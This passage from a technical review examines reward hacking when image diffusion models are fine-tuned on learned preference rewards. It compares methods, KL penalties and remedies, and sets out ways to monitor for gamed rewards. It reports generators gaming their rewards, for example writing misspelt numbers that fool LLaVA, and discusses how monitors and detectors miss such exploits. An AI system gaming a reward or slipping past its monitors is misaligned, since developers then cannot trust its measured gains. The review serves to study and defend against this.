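Reinforcement learning needs many more images than training with a reward gradient, because it gets only one number per image, while the gradient gives a direction of change for every pixel. In Clark and colleagues' comparison, DDPO had to score 50,000 images to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4.

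### Do gradients make hacking easier?

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) suggested that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward model's gradients. The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with several methods, using the same 1.5 million user prompts, until each method's reward levelled off. Human raters then compared the images for 400 prompts.

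| Method | ImageReward (trained on) | Aesthetic score | Human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |

ReFL reached by far the highest reward, but its images were over-detailed and noisy. It was also the most heavily optimised, so its low ranking doesn't show that using gradients caused the problem. The comparison between DRaFT and reinforcement learning is fairer because their rewards were almost equal, and raters preferred reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement-learning runs kept training on real captioned images to prevent over-optimisation, and DRaFT's algorithm doesn't do this. Reward-weighted training, which trains on the base model's own images and gives high-scoring ones more weight, ranked second with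 the smallest gain in reward. The ranking may therefore reflect how much each method changed the generator as much as how it used the reward.

Reinforcement learning can hack a reward. The noisy lettering pictures in He and colleagues' run came from reinforcement learning on a reward that has no gradient. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) also saw reward hacking with a more efficient form of reinforcement learning. They trained a second network, called a critic, to predict the finished image's reward from a partly denoised image. Training on GenEval's object checks raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 0.20 to 0.98, but training on these checks alone often produced pictures with the right objects and little or no background. With preference rewards, the generator converged on a few styles and colours.

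In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score with DDPO and with AlignProp, a gradient method similar to DRaFT, and compared the results at equal reward. When both generators had reached a score of about 7, their images showed uniform styles, backgrounds and sunlight. With 100 weight updates per round of images instead of two, DDPO trained faster but over-optimised more.

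Gradient methods probably begin to exploit a reward's errors after fewer images than reinforcement learning does, and they can exploit some errors that random sampling would miss. A developer with a differentiable reward can reasonably choose a gradient method for its speed, but should then save and inspect checkpoints more often. Reinforcement learning is the usual choice for rewards without a gradient, but it eventually exploits many of the same errors.

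### When a group's scores are nearly equal

GRPO methods usually convert each image's reward R into an advantage, which sets how strongly the update favours or penalises that image:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

*Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on a reinforcement-learning method for image generators, attributes some reward hacking to this division magnifying tiny differences. The invented scores below show the effect for two groups of four images.

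| Scores | Advantages | Differences from the mean, without division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.280, 0.281, 0.281, 0.282 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | −0.001, 0, 0, 0.001 |
| 0.200, 0.280, 0.280, 0.360 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | −0.080, 0, 0, 0.080 |

The advantages are identical in both rows. If the reward model's scores are only reliable to within about 0.002, the ranking in the top row is meaningless, yet it affects the update as much as the ranking in the bottom row. Without the division, the top row's effect would be 80 times smaller.

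Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A preference model compares the images in pairs, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. A group of 24 images requires 276 comparisons, and He and colleagues object to this amount of computation. Win rates don't remove noise by themselves. If the preference model always favours the image that scores 0.001 higher, that image still gets the top win rate. The method helps only if direct comparison distinguishes similar images better than separate scores do.

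He et al. leave out the division. After 2,000 steps of training on GenEval's checks, the HPSv3 score was 6.91 without the division and 6.73 with it, while the GenEval score was only 0.01 lower without it. But the base model scores 9.70 on HPSv3, so magnified noise explains very little of the drop in that run.

The division also weakens a KL penalty relative to the reward as training proceeds. Dividing rewards by a standard deviation σ while keeping the penalty's weight β fixed gives an effective reward weight λ of 1/(βσ), which rises as the images become more alike and σ shrinks. With this normalisation, the shrinking spread of HPSv3's scores described earlier would raise the effective λ by about 30%.

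### What a KL penalty actually produces

Stopping training early is the simplest way to limit over-optimisation. It needs no extra computation, but someone has to decide when the images are at their best. A KL penalty is meant to produce the tilted distribution, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that it fails to do so when the finished image depends on the starting noise.

Generation starts from random noise z and ends with an image x. Tuning changes the denoising steps but not the distribution of z. With the usual penalty, the best possible generator therefore produces

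p(z, x) = p_base(z, x) × exp(λr(x)) / E_base[exp(λr) | z]

The denominator is the average of exp(λr) over the images that the base model makes from the same starting noise z. It cancels any advantage that one starting noise has over another, so tuning can favour the better images from a given z but not the values of z that usually lead to good images.

For example, suppose two starting noises are equally likely. The base model makes a good image 10% of the time from the first and 90% of the time from the second, so half of its images are good. Good images score two points more than the rest. At λ = 1, the tilted distribution contains 88% good images. The usual penalty gives 45% good images from the first noise and 99% from the second, an average of 72%. If the starting noise completely determined the image, the share of good images under the usual penalty would stay at 50% for any λ.

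Adding enough noise during tuning fixes this by making the finished image independent of z. The denominator is then the same for every z and cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the required noise schedule memoryless. For the flow models described earlier, its variance per unit of time is 2t/(1 − t), which grows without bound as t approaches 1 (pure noise) and falls to zero as the image becomes clean.

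Their algorithm, Adjoint Matching, generates an image with this schedule and calculates the reward's gradient for the finished image. It carries the gradient back through the base model's denoising steps to get a target correction for each step. The generator then learns to match these corrections by minimising the squared error. The team reports that the gains extended to preference rewards not used in training.

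Adjoint Matching makes λ mean what the formula says, but it does not make the reward any better.

### The dispute over KL penalties

Liang and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty mainly delays hacking. Runs with the penalty gained reward more slowly, but at a similar reward their images showed much the same faults as those from runs without it. Results from He and colleagues seem to contradict this. The table gives final scores after 600 training steps on lettering and 2,000 on GenEval. All the runs without GARDO, their own method, omit the division by the standard deviation.

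| Restraint | Lettering: text accuracy | Lettering: HPSv3 | GenEval: trained score | GenEval: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| None | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The ordinary penalty kept HPSv3 above the base model's level, whereas unrestrained training lowered it. But the penalised runs also reached a lower trained score, so they may just have stopped earlier on the same training course. Settling this would require HPSv3 scores from the unrestrained runs when their trained scores passed 0.86 and 0.81.

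Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) come closer to a comparison at equal reward in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with FlowDPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected images. The preferences reflected only whether the lettering was correct. The effect of the penalty depended on the guidance scale, a sampling setting that controls how strongly the image follows the prompt.

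| Guidance scale | KL penalty | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | No | 0.93 | 7.18 | 0.49 |
| 2.0 | Yes | 0.92 | 6.58 | 0.56 |
| 4.5 | No | 0.70 | 6.83 | 0.46 |
| 4.5 | Yes | 0.92 | 8.58 | 0.62 |

At scale 2.0, text accuracy was almost equal with and without the penalty, which lowered HPSv3 and raised GenEval. This fits Liang and colleagues' view reasonably well. At scale 4.5, the penalty improved all three scores, but the team saw a noticeable loss of quality in the penalised generator's pictures.

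The three-image example shows why theory gives no guarantee either way. Many mixtures of images have a mean proxy reward of 0.95. One with only ordinary and better images has a true value of 0.95, while another with only ordinary and flawed images has a true value of −0.63. An ideal KL penalty selects the mixture closest to the base model, which has a true value of −0.04. Closeness to the base model is a rough guide to quality, so the penalty can beat a method that moves directly towards the flawed images, but it isn't designed to find the best mixture.

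The evidence supports using a KL penalty, mostly because it slows training and so makes it easier to stop at the right point. Using the penalty is not a reason to keep training until the reward matches that of a run without it.

### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO produced the clearest exception to Liang and colleagues' rule. In the lettering run, it matched the text accuracy of unrestrained training and scored 1.43 points higher on HPSv3. Its main idea is to apply the KL penalty only to images whose reward seems implausibly high.

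To decide which images to penalise, GARDO scores every image in a batch with the training reward and two others, ImageReward and the aesthetic score. For each reward, it calculates the share of the batch that each image beats. An image's uncertainty is its share on the training reward minus its average share on the other two. For example, if an image beats 95% of the batch on lettering, the training reward, but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward, its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. GARDO penalises only the images with the highest uncertainty, roughly 10% of the batch.

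GARDO also replaces the reference model from which it measures KL divergence. Whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps, the current generator becomes the new reference. These resets stop the penalty from holding back a generator that has improved, but they would be risky under an ordinary KL penalty. If training reached the tilted distribution at λ = 1 each time, two resets would give the same result as λ = 3 from the start. In the three-image example, the share of flawed images would rise from 1.7% to 74%. GARDO therefore has to rely on its selective penalty for protection, which depends on the auxiliary rewards detecting the flaw. If all three rewards overrate an image, its uncertainty is low and GARDO does not penalise it.

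The third part of GARDO encourages variety. It multiplies each image's advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, but only if the advantage is positive, so an odd-looking image with a poor reward gains nothing. In the GenEval run, this raised the team's diversity measure from 19.98 to 24.95, above the base model's 21.84.

A counting test by He and colleagues shows the benefit of this freedom. They trained models on prompts with one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The base model got the number right 1% of the time. Training with a KL penalty on every image raised this to 9% with β = 0.04 and 27% with β = 0.01. Training without a penalty reached 28%, and GARDO reached 38%.

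GARDO still needs a stopping point. When the lettering run continued from 600 to 1,400 steps, text accuracy rose to 0.96 but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, below the base model's level. HPSv3 is also a better measure of GARDO's results than ImageReward or the aesthetic score, because GARDO uses those two in selecting which images to penalise.

### Other explanations and their remedies

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, blame the sharp peaks in the reward described earlier. Their method, RSA-FT, replaces an image's score with the lowest score in its neighbourhood, which they approximate with one step downhill:

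flattened reward = r(x − ρ × ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖)

Here ρ is the step size. RSA-FT also makes a similar downhill change to the generator's weights before calculating each update. In the three-image example, flattening could lower the flawed images' score from 3 to 0.5, their score in the repaired proxy, if the 3 came from a narrow peak. The score would not change if every slight variation of a flawed image also scored 3.

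While tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, Kim and Sim measured sharpness as the drop in reward after the downhill step. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. However, these measurements come from successive points in training, and any two quantities that change steadily during a run will be correlated. The tuning results are more useful, and the table gives their AlignProp scores on HPSv2's test prompts.

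| Generator | HPSv2.1 (trained on) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

RSA-FT turned AlignProp's small loss on PickScore into a gain. It also raised the trained reward by seven points, which is unexpected for a method meant to restrain optimisation. ReFL reached 34.95 on the same test without RSA-FT, so the plain AlignProp run seems to have trained badly, and part of the gain may come from more effective optimisation. In a study with 17 people, raters preferred the RSA-FT images in 57% to 68% of comparisons with ReFL and another gradient method, DRTune. Kim and Sim consider that study too small to be conclusive, and they tested only gradient methods.

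Han and colleagues call leaving the image manifold a root cause of reward hacking. The manifold is the thin set of pixel patterns that the pretrained generator can produce, surrounded by a vast space of patterns that don't look like real images. They prove that a small training step leaves the manifold if it moves an image even partly at right angles to it. FlowDPO is at risk because its loss falls not only when the model gets better at reconstructing preferred images but also when it gets worse at reconstructing rejected ones, and most of the many ways to get worse don't lead to a realistic image.

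They showed this with points on a curved surface, part of which they labelled as preferred. With its weakest restraint, FlowDPO placed 92% of points above or below the preferred regions, but none of them on the surface. Their remedy, ThermoDPO, adds a penalty for reconstructing the preferred images badly. It placed 92.7% of points in the preferred regions and kept 92.2% of all points on the surface.

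On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at guidance scale 4.5, ThermoDPO raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.87 and HPSv3 from 8.68 to 9.46. Ordinary training on only the preferred images raised text accuracy less, to 0.74, but raised HPSv3 slightly more, to 9.59. The ordinary method is a good first attempt for anyone who already has preference pairs, because it needs no new loss.

Drift cannot be the only cause. The base model in the three-image example already produces the flawed images, so they are on its manifold, and tuning only makes them more common. The theorem shows when an update leaves the manifold, but not whether images off the manifold will get higher rewards. Han and colleagues' experiments use a fixed set of pairs, so they don't cover reinforcement learning, where the generator keeps producing new images.

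Zhang and colleagues developed an earlier remedy, TDPO-R. Like Liang and colleagues' method, it gives every denoising step its own feedback. The feedback comes from a critic, a small network that predicts the final reward from a partly denoised image. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the critic relied too heavily on what it had learned early in training, so they periodically reset its active neurons to random values. This reduced over-optimisation, while resetting the inactive neurons made it worse. When they trained on the aesthetic score and evaluated with ImageReward, resetting the active neurons worked better than a KL penalty. They compared the methods at equal trained reward, so slower training does not explain the difference. The evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the aesthetic runs used only 45 prompts, each the name of an animal.

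### Setting the reward weight and the stopping point

No published value of λ, the weight on the KL penalty, is safe to copy. Jena and colleagues tuned two generators on PickScore using DRaFT with a KL penalty. Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave its best images at λ = 0.1 and broke down at λ = 10, but the larger Stable Diffusion XL worked well at λ = 10. Each setting needed a separate run of 32 H100 GPU-hours.

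A developer can limit the cost with a procedure like this:

1. Score a few hundred base-model images and divide the reward by its typical spread for one prompt. Keep this number fixed during training, so that it doesn't magnify noise as the images become more alike.
2. Run short trials with λ at widely spaced values, such as 0.1, 1 and 10, then a few more around the best one.
3. Save checkpoints often and plot a second preference score against the trained reward. Plotting it against training steps would make a slow run look safer than it is.
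4. Choose the checkpoint and λ at which the second score peaks, or slightly before. That score has now influenced the choice, so keep another measure, preferably human judgement, for the final test.

The mathematics of the tilted distribution gives a more direct test of when to stop. For each prompt,

rate of change of mean true value with λ = Cov(proxy reward, true value)

where the covariance is taken over the current generator's images. True value keeps rising as long as the proxy and true preference go up and down together among those images. In the three-image example, the covariance reaches zero at λ = 1.24, exactly where the true value peaks. A tester can estimate it by generating new pairs at each checkpoint and asking people which image is better and by how much.

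The size of the proxy's errors matters as well as their number. At the peak in that example, the proxy still ranks 86% of pairs of different kinds correctly, but its rare errors are large enough to cancel out the benefit of its correct rankings. Counting agreements alone would suggest that training could safely continue. If people can rate only a few pairs, those with the largest gaps in reward should come first.

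Developers can reduce the strength of tuning after training. Most tuning leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. A developer can multiply the added weights by a number s between 0 and 1 and generate images at several values of s without retraining. Clark and colleagues found that this scaling worked better than KL penalties or early stopping. Jena and colleagues prove that, close to the optimum and under a convexity assumption, scaling is equivalent to penalising changes to the weights. With s = 0.5, the penalty counts as much as the original training loss.

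Jena and colleagues criticise both this scaling and KL penalties for restraining every denoising step equally, although early steps mostly determine the composition and later ones add detail. They propose Annealed Importance Guidance, which starts each image with the base model and gradually shifts to the tuned one. In a user study, it produced more varied and better images than the tuned generator alone.

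### Errors close to the base model

Limiting optimisation relies on the reward being reliable near the base model and less reliable further away. The covariance formula shows that if the proxy and true preference covary negatively across the base model's own images (λ = 0), true value falls as soon as tuning begins.

Suppose that half of a base model's images have natural colours and half are oversaturated. People prefer the natural ones, but the reward scores the oversaturated ones a point higher. Tuning at λ = 1 raises the oversaturated share to 73%. Tuning at λ = 0.1 raises it to 52%, which is less harmful but still worse than no tuning. Stopping early can't improve on the base model either, because tuning makes the images worse from the first step. A selective penalty helps only if some other reward scores natural colours higher.

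The sign can also differ between prompts. ImageReward was little better than chance at judging images of four objects but quite good at judging images of two. A single λ can therefore improve results on one kind of prompt without helping the other, and dropping the prompts on which the reward fails may work better than weakening training on all of them.

Limiting optimisation also preserves the base model's weaknesses. In He and colleagues' counting experiment, accuracy on the trained range of one to nine objects was 41% with a KL penalty of β = 0.04 and 77% without a penalty. The reward measured the number of objects correctly, so the penalty mostly blocked a real improvement.

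## Recognising a gamed reward during training

Developers can stop a run in time only if they notice early that tuning has begun to exploit the reward. The exploitation seldom shows in the proxy reward but is usually visible in the images, and each kind of reward tends to damage them differently. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute this to compression. When training reduces complicated preferences to one number, easily measured traits such as high contrast survive and come to dominate the score.

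| Training reward | What the images came to show | Why the score rose or held up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Saturated colours and vivid backgrounds, with objects in the wrong places | People often chose the more colourful picture | Hong and colleagues |
| Object detector, or a model scoring prompt match (ORM) | Bare scenes built around a central object | A large, isolated object is easy to recognise | Hong and colleagues |
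| GenEval's object checks | Missing or simplified backgrounds, repeated layouts | The checks ignore everything except the requested objects | Liang and colleagues |
| Text reader | Noise around the lettering, blurred backgrounds | Only the transcription counts | He and colleagues |
| Latent reward (DiNa-LRM) | People nobody asked for, drift towards anime | Pictures with people score higher, and probably illustrations too | Liu and colleagues |
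| ImageReward, through its gradient | Over-detailed, noisy texture | The gradient probably finds fine patterns that random sampling would miss | Zhang and colleagues |
| HPS, through its gradient | Distorted sharpness, vertical stripes | Probably the same | Ba and colleagues |
| CLIP, through its gradient | Pixelated texture, lost detail | Probably the same | Ba and colleagues |
| Vision-language model (LLaVA), on counting prompts | Misspelt number words written in the picture | LLaVA took the writing as evidence of the number | Black and colleagues |
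| Incompressibility (large image files) | Pure noise | Noise compresses badly | Black and colleagues |
| Every reward tried on Janus-Pro | Duplicated limbs, merged objects | No reward consistently marked them down | Hong and colleagues |

One of the earliest and clearest examples of a gamed reward comes from Black and colleagues, who used DDPO to train an image generator on prompts of the form "n animals", with a reward based on LLaVA. The generator learned to write text resembling the requested number instead of drawing that many animals. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". The misspelled text was close enough to fool LLaVA. Researchers call this a typographic attack, because writing in an image overrides what the image shows. On their project page, Black and colleagues report that the generator eventually destroyed all meaningful content with every objective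 they tried.

Unlike the flaws in the other rows of the table, the duplicated limbs in the last row were probably a side effect and not something the rewards encouraged. HPS and the object detector did not reliably register such artefacts in the 202 test pairs. A flaw that barely affects the proxy reward does not show up in the reward curve, so monitoring the curve will miss it.

A developer can test whether a reward favours a suspected trait by editing images. For example, they can raise the colour saturation of a few hundred base-model images, change nothing else, and score both versions. If the edited versions score higher, tuning will probably push towards saturation. A similar test, writing "six" above a picture of eight turtles, could have exposed LLaVA's weakness before any training.

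The signs can appear at very different times. In the Janus-Pro runs, which lasted about 3,000 steps, the scores of the HPS-trained generator began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Liang and colleagues saw shortcuts very early when they trained on GenEval's checks, and the experts in Ba and colleagues' study saw damage from HPS by step 200 of a gradient run. The number of images per step differs between these methods, so no single checking interval suits them all, but checks should be frequent at first.

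### Loss of variety

Every picture a generator makes can look good on its own while all its pictures for a prompt look alike. Detecting this requires several images of the same prompt, made from different starting noise, and a measure of how much they differ. The usual choice is LPIPS, which passes two images through a pretrained recognition network and measures the distance between their internal features. For m images of one prompt, the diversity score is the average over all pairs:

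diversity = 2/(m(m − 1)) × sum of the distances between pairs

Eight images give 28 pairs. The developer averages the result over many prompts and compares it with the base model's.

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, compared tuning methods in this way. They used each method to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score until that score rose from 5.5 to about 6.0, so differences in the trained reward explain little of the variation in their other results. Their own method, SGPO, applies the preference reward only during the middle denoising steps and rewards staying close to the base model's image in the late steps. The table shows some of their results. The Inception Score rises when a recognition network sorts the images confidently into many different categories.

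| Generator | PickScore | ImageReward | LPIPS diversity | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.646 | 30.31 |
| DDPO | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.601 | 26.17 |
| B2Diff | 21.09 | 0.965 | 0.647 | 26.21 |
| DenseReward | 21.41 | 0.723 | 0.548 | 27.89 |
| TDPO | 21.31 | 0.676 | 0.517 | 25.95 |
| SGPO | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.653 | 29.81 |

TDPO's images were a fifth less diverse than the base model's, but its PickScore was slightly higher, so someone tracking only PickScore would have missed the loss. ImageReward fell sharply, but it scores one image at a time, so the drop must have come from some other fault. Yan and colleagues describe the less varied generators as repeating a few high-reward patterns, with similar backgrounds and layouts.

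The two diversity measures can also disagree. B2Diff matched the base model on LPIPS but had nearly the lowest Inception Score. An average distance can stay fairly high even when the images collapse onto a few templates. Suppose the base model's images are all 0.65 apart, and tuning leaves only two templates, 0.75 apart, with images of the same template 0.2 apart. If four of eight images follow each template, the average distance is still 0.51, but the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour falls from 0.65 to 0.2. Both the average and nearest-neighbour distances are therefore worth recording.

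Distances between images from the same prompt can also miss a style that spreads across prompts. For example, every landscape and portrait may acquire the same golden light while images from one prompt still differ in composition. Comparing images from different prompts, again relative to the base model, helps reveal the shared style.

A generator can lose variety without gaming the reward. If the base model draws between two and seven dogs when the prompt asks for four, a generator that always draws four will be less varied but more accurate. Loss of variety is therefore a separate fault, which a developer has to weigh against the gain in quality.

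### The same prompts at every checkpoint

The simplest way to monitor training is to generate a sheet of images at every checkpoint from the same prompts and the same starting noise. If the sampler also adds noise during generation, the developer should keep that noise the same too. Any difference between two sheets then comes from training rather than random noise.

The prompts should allow the known exploits to appear. A prompt for a landscape without people would have revealed DiNa-LRM's unrequested figures, and one that names no style would have revealed its drift towards anime. Other useful prompts ask for a sign in a detailed street, several animals, or a person holding a tool. Simple prompts also work, such as "a photo of a cow", for which Hong and colleagues show unnatural colours after training on HPS and duplicated or distorted animals after training on the detector or ORM.

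People looking at such sheets can notice faults that nobody predicted, which is their main advantage over automatic scores, but people are bad at noticing slow change. If saturation rises a little at each checkpoint, every sheet looks much like the one before, so the comparison should always include the base model's images.

Rare faults will also go unnoticed. A sheet with 40 prompts and four images of each contains 160 images. A flaw that affects 1% of the generator's output has a 20% chance of not appearing on the sheet, and one that affects 0.1% has an 85% chance. Because the noise is fixed, looking at the same sheet again does not help. A second set with new prompts and noise at each checkpoint would catch more faults, but its images would be harder to compare across checkpoints.

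### A second score beside the proxy

Researchers can use a second preference score to check thousands of images. It is a useful warning if that score stops rising with the trained reward, as PickScore did in long runs on DiNa-LRM. In those runs, Liu and colleagues also saw the trained reward level off or begin to fluctuate widely, which can be a late sign of trouble.

The second score has to measure something different from the trained one. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS, the aesthetic score also rose, but measures of object placement and prompt match fell. When they trained a larger Janus-Pro on the detector, ORM also rose, because both scores depend on recognisable objects. In both cases, a monitor of the same type as the reward would have shown steady progress.

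Scores designed to measure image quality do not reliably detect artefacts. MANIQA and DeQA are networks that rate image quality, but on the 202 artefact pairs MANIQA scored the flawed image higher 122 times and DeQA 98 times. DeQA scores fell during training on the detector and on ORM, so DeQA can register some loss of quality, but it is not useful for identifying faults such as a third arm. ArtifactReward, which was built for such faults, did not rise meaningfully in any run that did not train on it.

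Averages can also mislead. When Ba and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on HPS alone, its average CLIP score on their test prompts rose from 0.337 to 0.350. Yet only 37% of images scored higher than their base-model counterparts, so large gains on a minority of images must have raised the average. With fixed prompts, a developer can plot this share beside the average.

Ba and colleagues also tested whether statistics of the training rewards could serve as a warning sign. They generated 50 images from one prompt at each checkpoint of a training run. Experts saw collapse in this run from step 200 and blamed it on HPS.

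| Step | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean HPS | 0.256 | 0.253 | 0.245 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
| Mean CLIP | 0.288 | 0.267 | 0.220 | 0.192 | 0.159 |
| Mean ICT | 0.784 | 0.833 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| KL divergence, for HPS | 9.2 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 19.6 |

The paper concludes that neither the mean nor the spread of the rewards shows a clear abnormality. The KL divergence did jump at step 200, but for all four training rewards at once, so it could not show which one was responsible. It also fell back at step 300, when the damage was still present, so a threshold-based alarm might have switched off.

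The conclusion about the mean is too pessimistic. The CLIP score fell by 45% between steps 100 and 500, which is a good reason to stop and look at the images, even if it doesn't show the cause. HPS also fell, which is odd if the generator was exploiting it. The collapse may have come from a conflict between the rewards or from unstable training.

They also object to the mean because scores vary too much between prompts. At step 300, the average CLIP scores for three prompts were 0.14, 0.22 and 0.30, a wider gap than the whole fall in the table. In ordinary training, each batch contains different prompts, so this variation can hide a decline. Scoring the same prompts at each checkpoint removes most of the problem.

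### A vision-language model as detector

Ba and colleagues' multi-reward system automates the inspection by using GPT-4o to check for known signs of collapse every 100 steps. The same reward produced similar damage under different tuning methods, so a developer can reuse examples of collapse from one method to another.

In one documented run, the detector reported over-saturation and vertical stripes at step 200. The system removed HPS from the training rewards and returned to the checkpoint from step 100. At step 600 the detector reported pixelated texture, so the system removed CLIP and went back to step 500. Training on the two remaining rewards showed no further collapse up to step 800. Each check took about 12 seconds and cost 1.5 cents, and together the checks made up 0.4% of total training cost.

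GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Two open models, Qwen3-VL-32B and GLM-4.5V, matched the experts on 87.5% and 84.0%. These agreement rates don't separate missed collapses, which let the damage grow for another 100 steps, from false alarms, which permanently discard a reward.

Suppose the detector correctly classifies 90.5% of healthy images, and its errors are independent. A healthy 800-step run with eight single-image checks would then have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Checking five images each time, and raising an alarm only if the detector flags most of them, would reduce this to about 6%.

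Repeated checks do not help if the detector misses the same fault every time. The detector has examples only of known kinds of collapse, so it may miss a new exploit at every check. If it receives only one image per prompt, it can't judge variety. Even a specialised model such as ArtifactReward has difficulty detecting fine structural errors.

A detector may also share weaknesses with the reward. Wang and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator can develop the same blind spots during training. If LLaVA had also been the detector in the counting run, it would probably have accepted the misspelt numbers. A detector built on a different model from the reward is safer, though two models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

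### When the monitor chooses the checkpoint

All these monitors are meant to influence the run. Once a developer uses one to choose a checkpoint, it no longer counts as a held-out measure, even if no gradient ever came from it.

Part of the problem is luck. Suppose that 20 checkpoints are equally good and that the second score measures each with an independent random error. The best of the 20 will on average score 1.87 standard errors above their true level, so a developer who reports that score will claim a gain that doesn't exist. Scoring more images reduces the standard error and therefore the false gain.

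Evaluating more images does not remove the score's systematic errors. If PickScore overrates saturated pictures, then among equally good checkpoints it will give the highest score to the one that produces the most saturated pictures. Choosing a checkpoint by PickScore is best-of-n selection applied to checkpoints instead of images. It biases the result in the same direction as training on PickScore directly, though much less, and the bias grows as the developer compares more runs and settings.

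The same holds for a detector that triggers a return to an earlier checkpoint. Training continues only from checkpoints that pass, so a clean report at the end is little evidence about faults the detector can't detect. Human inspection has this weakness too, since a developer who spends weeks adjusting a run to improve 40 familiar prompts will end up with a generator that does well on those prompts. The final comparison needs new prompts and at least one measure that was not used to select checkpoints or adjust the run.

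## Checking whether gains carry over to other preference measures

After choosing a checkpoint, developers usually run a final test in which they score its images and the base model's with preference measures that were not used in the run. If the checkpoint also scores higher on these measures, that is good evidence that the gain has carried over, but only if the measures could have shown a failure and the comparison was fair to the base model.

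### Measures with different errors

The three-image example shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose a developer tunes the generator on the faulty proxy and scores the results with one of three held-out measures. All three score ordinary and better images correctly and differ only in how they score flawed ones.

| Reward weight λ | Same error as the proxy (flawed = 3) | Flaw undetected (flawed = 0) | Correct (flawed = −2) |
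|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 2.39 | 0.18 | −1.29 |

A measure with the same error as the proxy follows the proxy. The middle column is more troubling because a measure that scores flawed images as ordinary has more than tripled at λ = 2, although the images are by then worse on average than the base model's. Its score rises because tuning also makes the better images more common. A useful held-out measure therefore has to give lower scores to images with the likely flaws, and the artefact-pair test described earlier can show which measures do.

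Measures that share a base model or training labels are likely to share errors. A visual pattern that distorts CLIP's features could raise PickScore, HPSv2, the LAION aesthetic score and CLIP's own score together. DiNa-LRM and HPSv3 are very different networks, but they were trained on the same comparisons and may have learned the same mistakes. When PickScore is the training reward, HPSv3 is a better check than HPSv2, and GenEval's object checks add information that doesn't depend on taste.

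Gao and colleagues' noise model, in which each extra point of trained score brings half a point of true value, can show how much shared errors inflate a result. Suppose the held-out score also equals the true value plus an error of the same variance. For every point of trained score, it then rises by

(1 + ρ)/2

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. With independent errors, the held-out score rises by 0.5 and gives the true gain exactly. With ρ = 0.8 it rises by 0.9, which overstates the true gain by 80%.

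Adding more measures from the same family does little to fix this. If the errors of m measures have pairwise correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as that of m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent measures. With ρ = 0.6, four measures give about the same precision as 1.4 independent ones.

PickScore and HPSv2 can still disagree. In their multi-reward study, Ba and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on HPS alone. The average ImageReward score rose from 1.150 to 1.179, but PickScore fell from 22.74 to 22.69. This disagreement is more informative than agreement would have been, because HPS and PickScore share an origin and are likely to agree whether or not the images improve.

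### New prompts and new measures

A gain can carry over to new prompts without carrying over to new measures. If a generator has learned to oversaturate everything, a reward that favours saturation will rise on any prompt, including new ones. A high score on new prompts from the reward used in training therefore shows that the generator learned something general, but not that people would like the images. The reverse can also happen. A generator tuned only on animals may draw them better by every measure but draw street scenes no better than before.

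Zhang and colleagues, who developed TDPO, tested separately whether gains carry over to a new measure and to new prompts. They tuned the generator on the aesthetic score with a list of animal names, then used ImageReward to evaluate it first on those names and then on animals not in the list. TDPO kept its advantage over the other methods on the new animals. This is a fairly easy test of new prompts, since portraits of different animals are much alike. The team also showed images for prompts that add a number, a colour, a second animal or a place, such as "Four wolves in the park". A generator that has learned a single high-scoring portrait style is more likely to fail on these.

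In *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, Shin, Shin and colleagues (2026) tuned on PickScore with prompts from Pick-a-Pic and tested on DrawBench, a separate prompt set. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, so it is probably most accurate on prompts of that kind, and testing on more of them would have been too easy.

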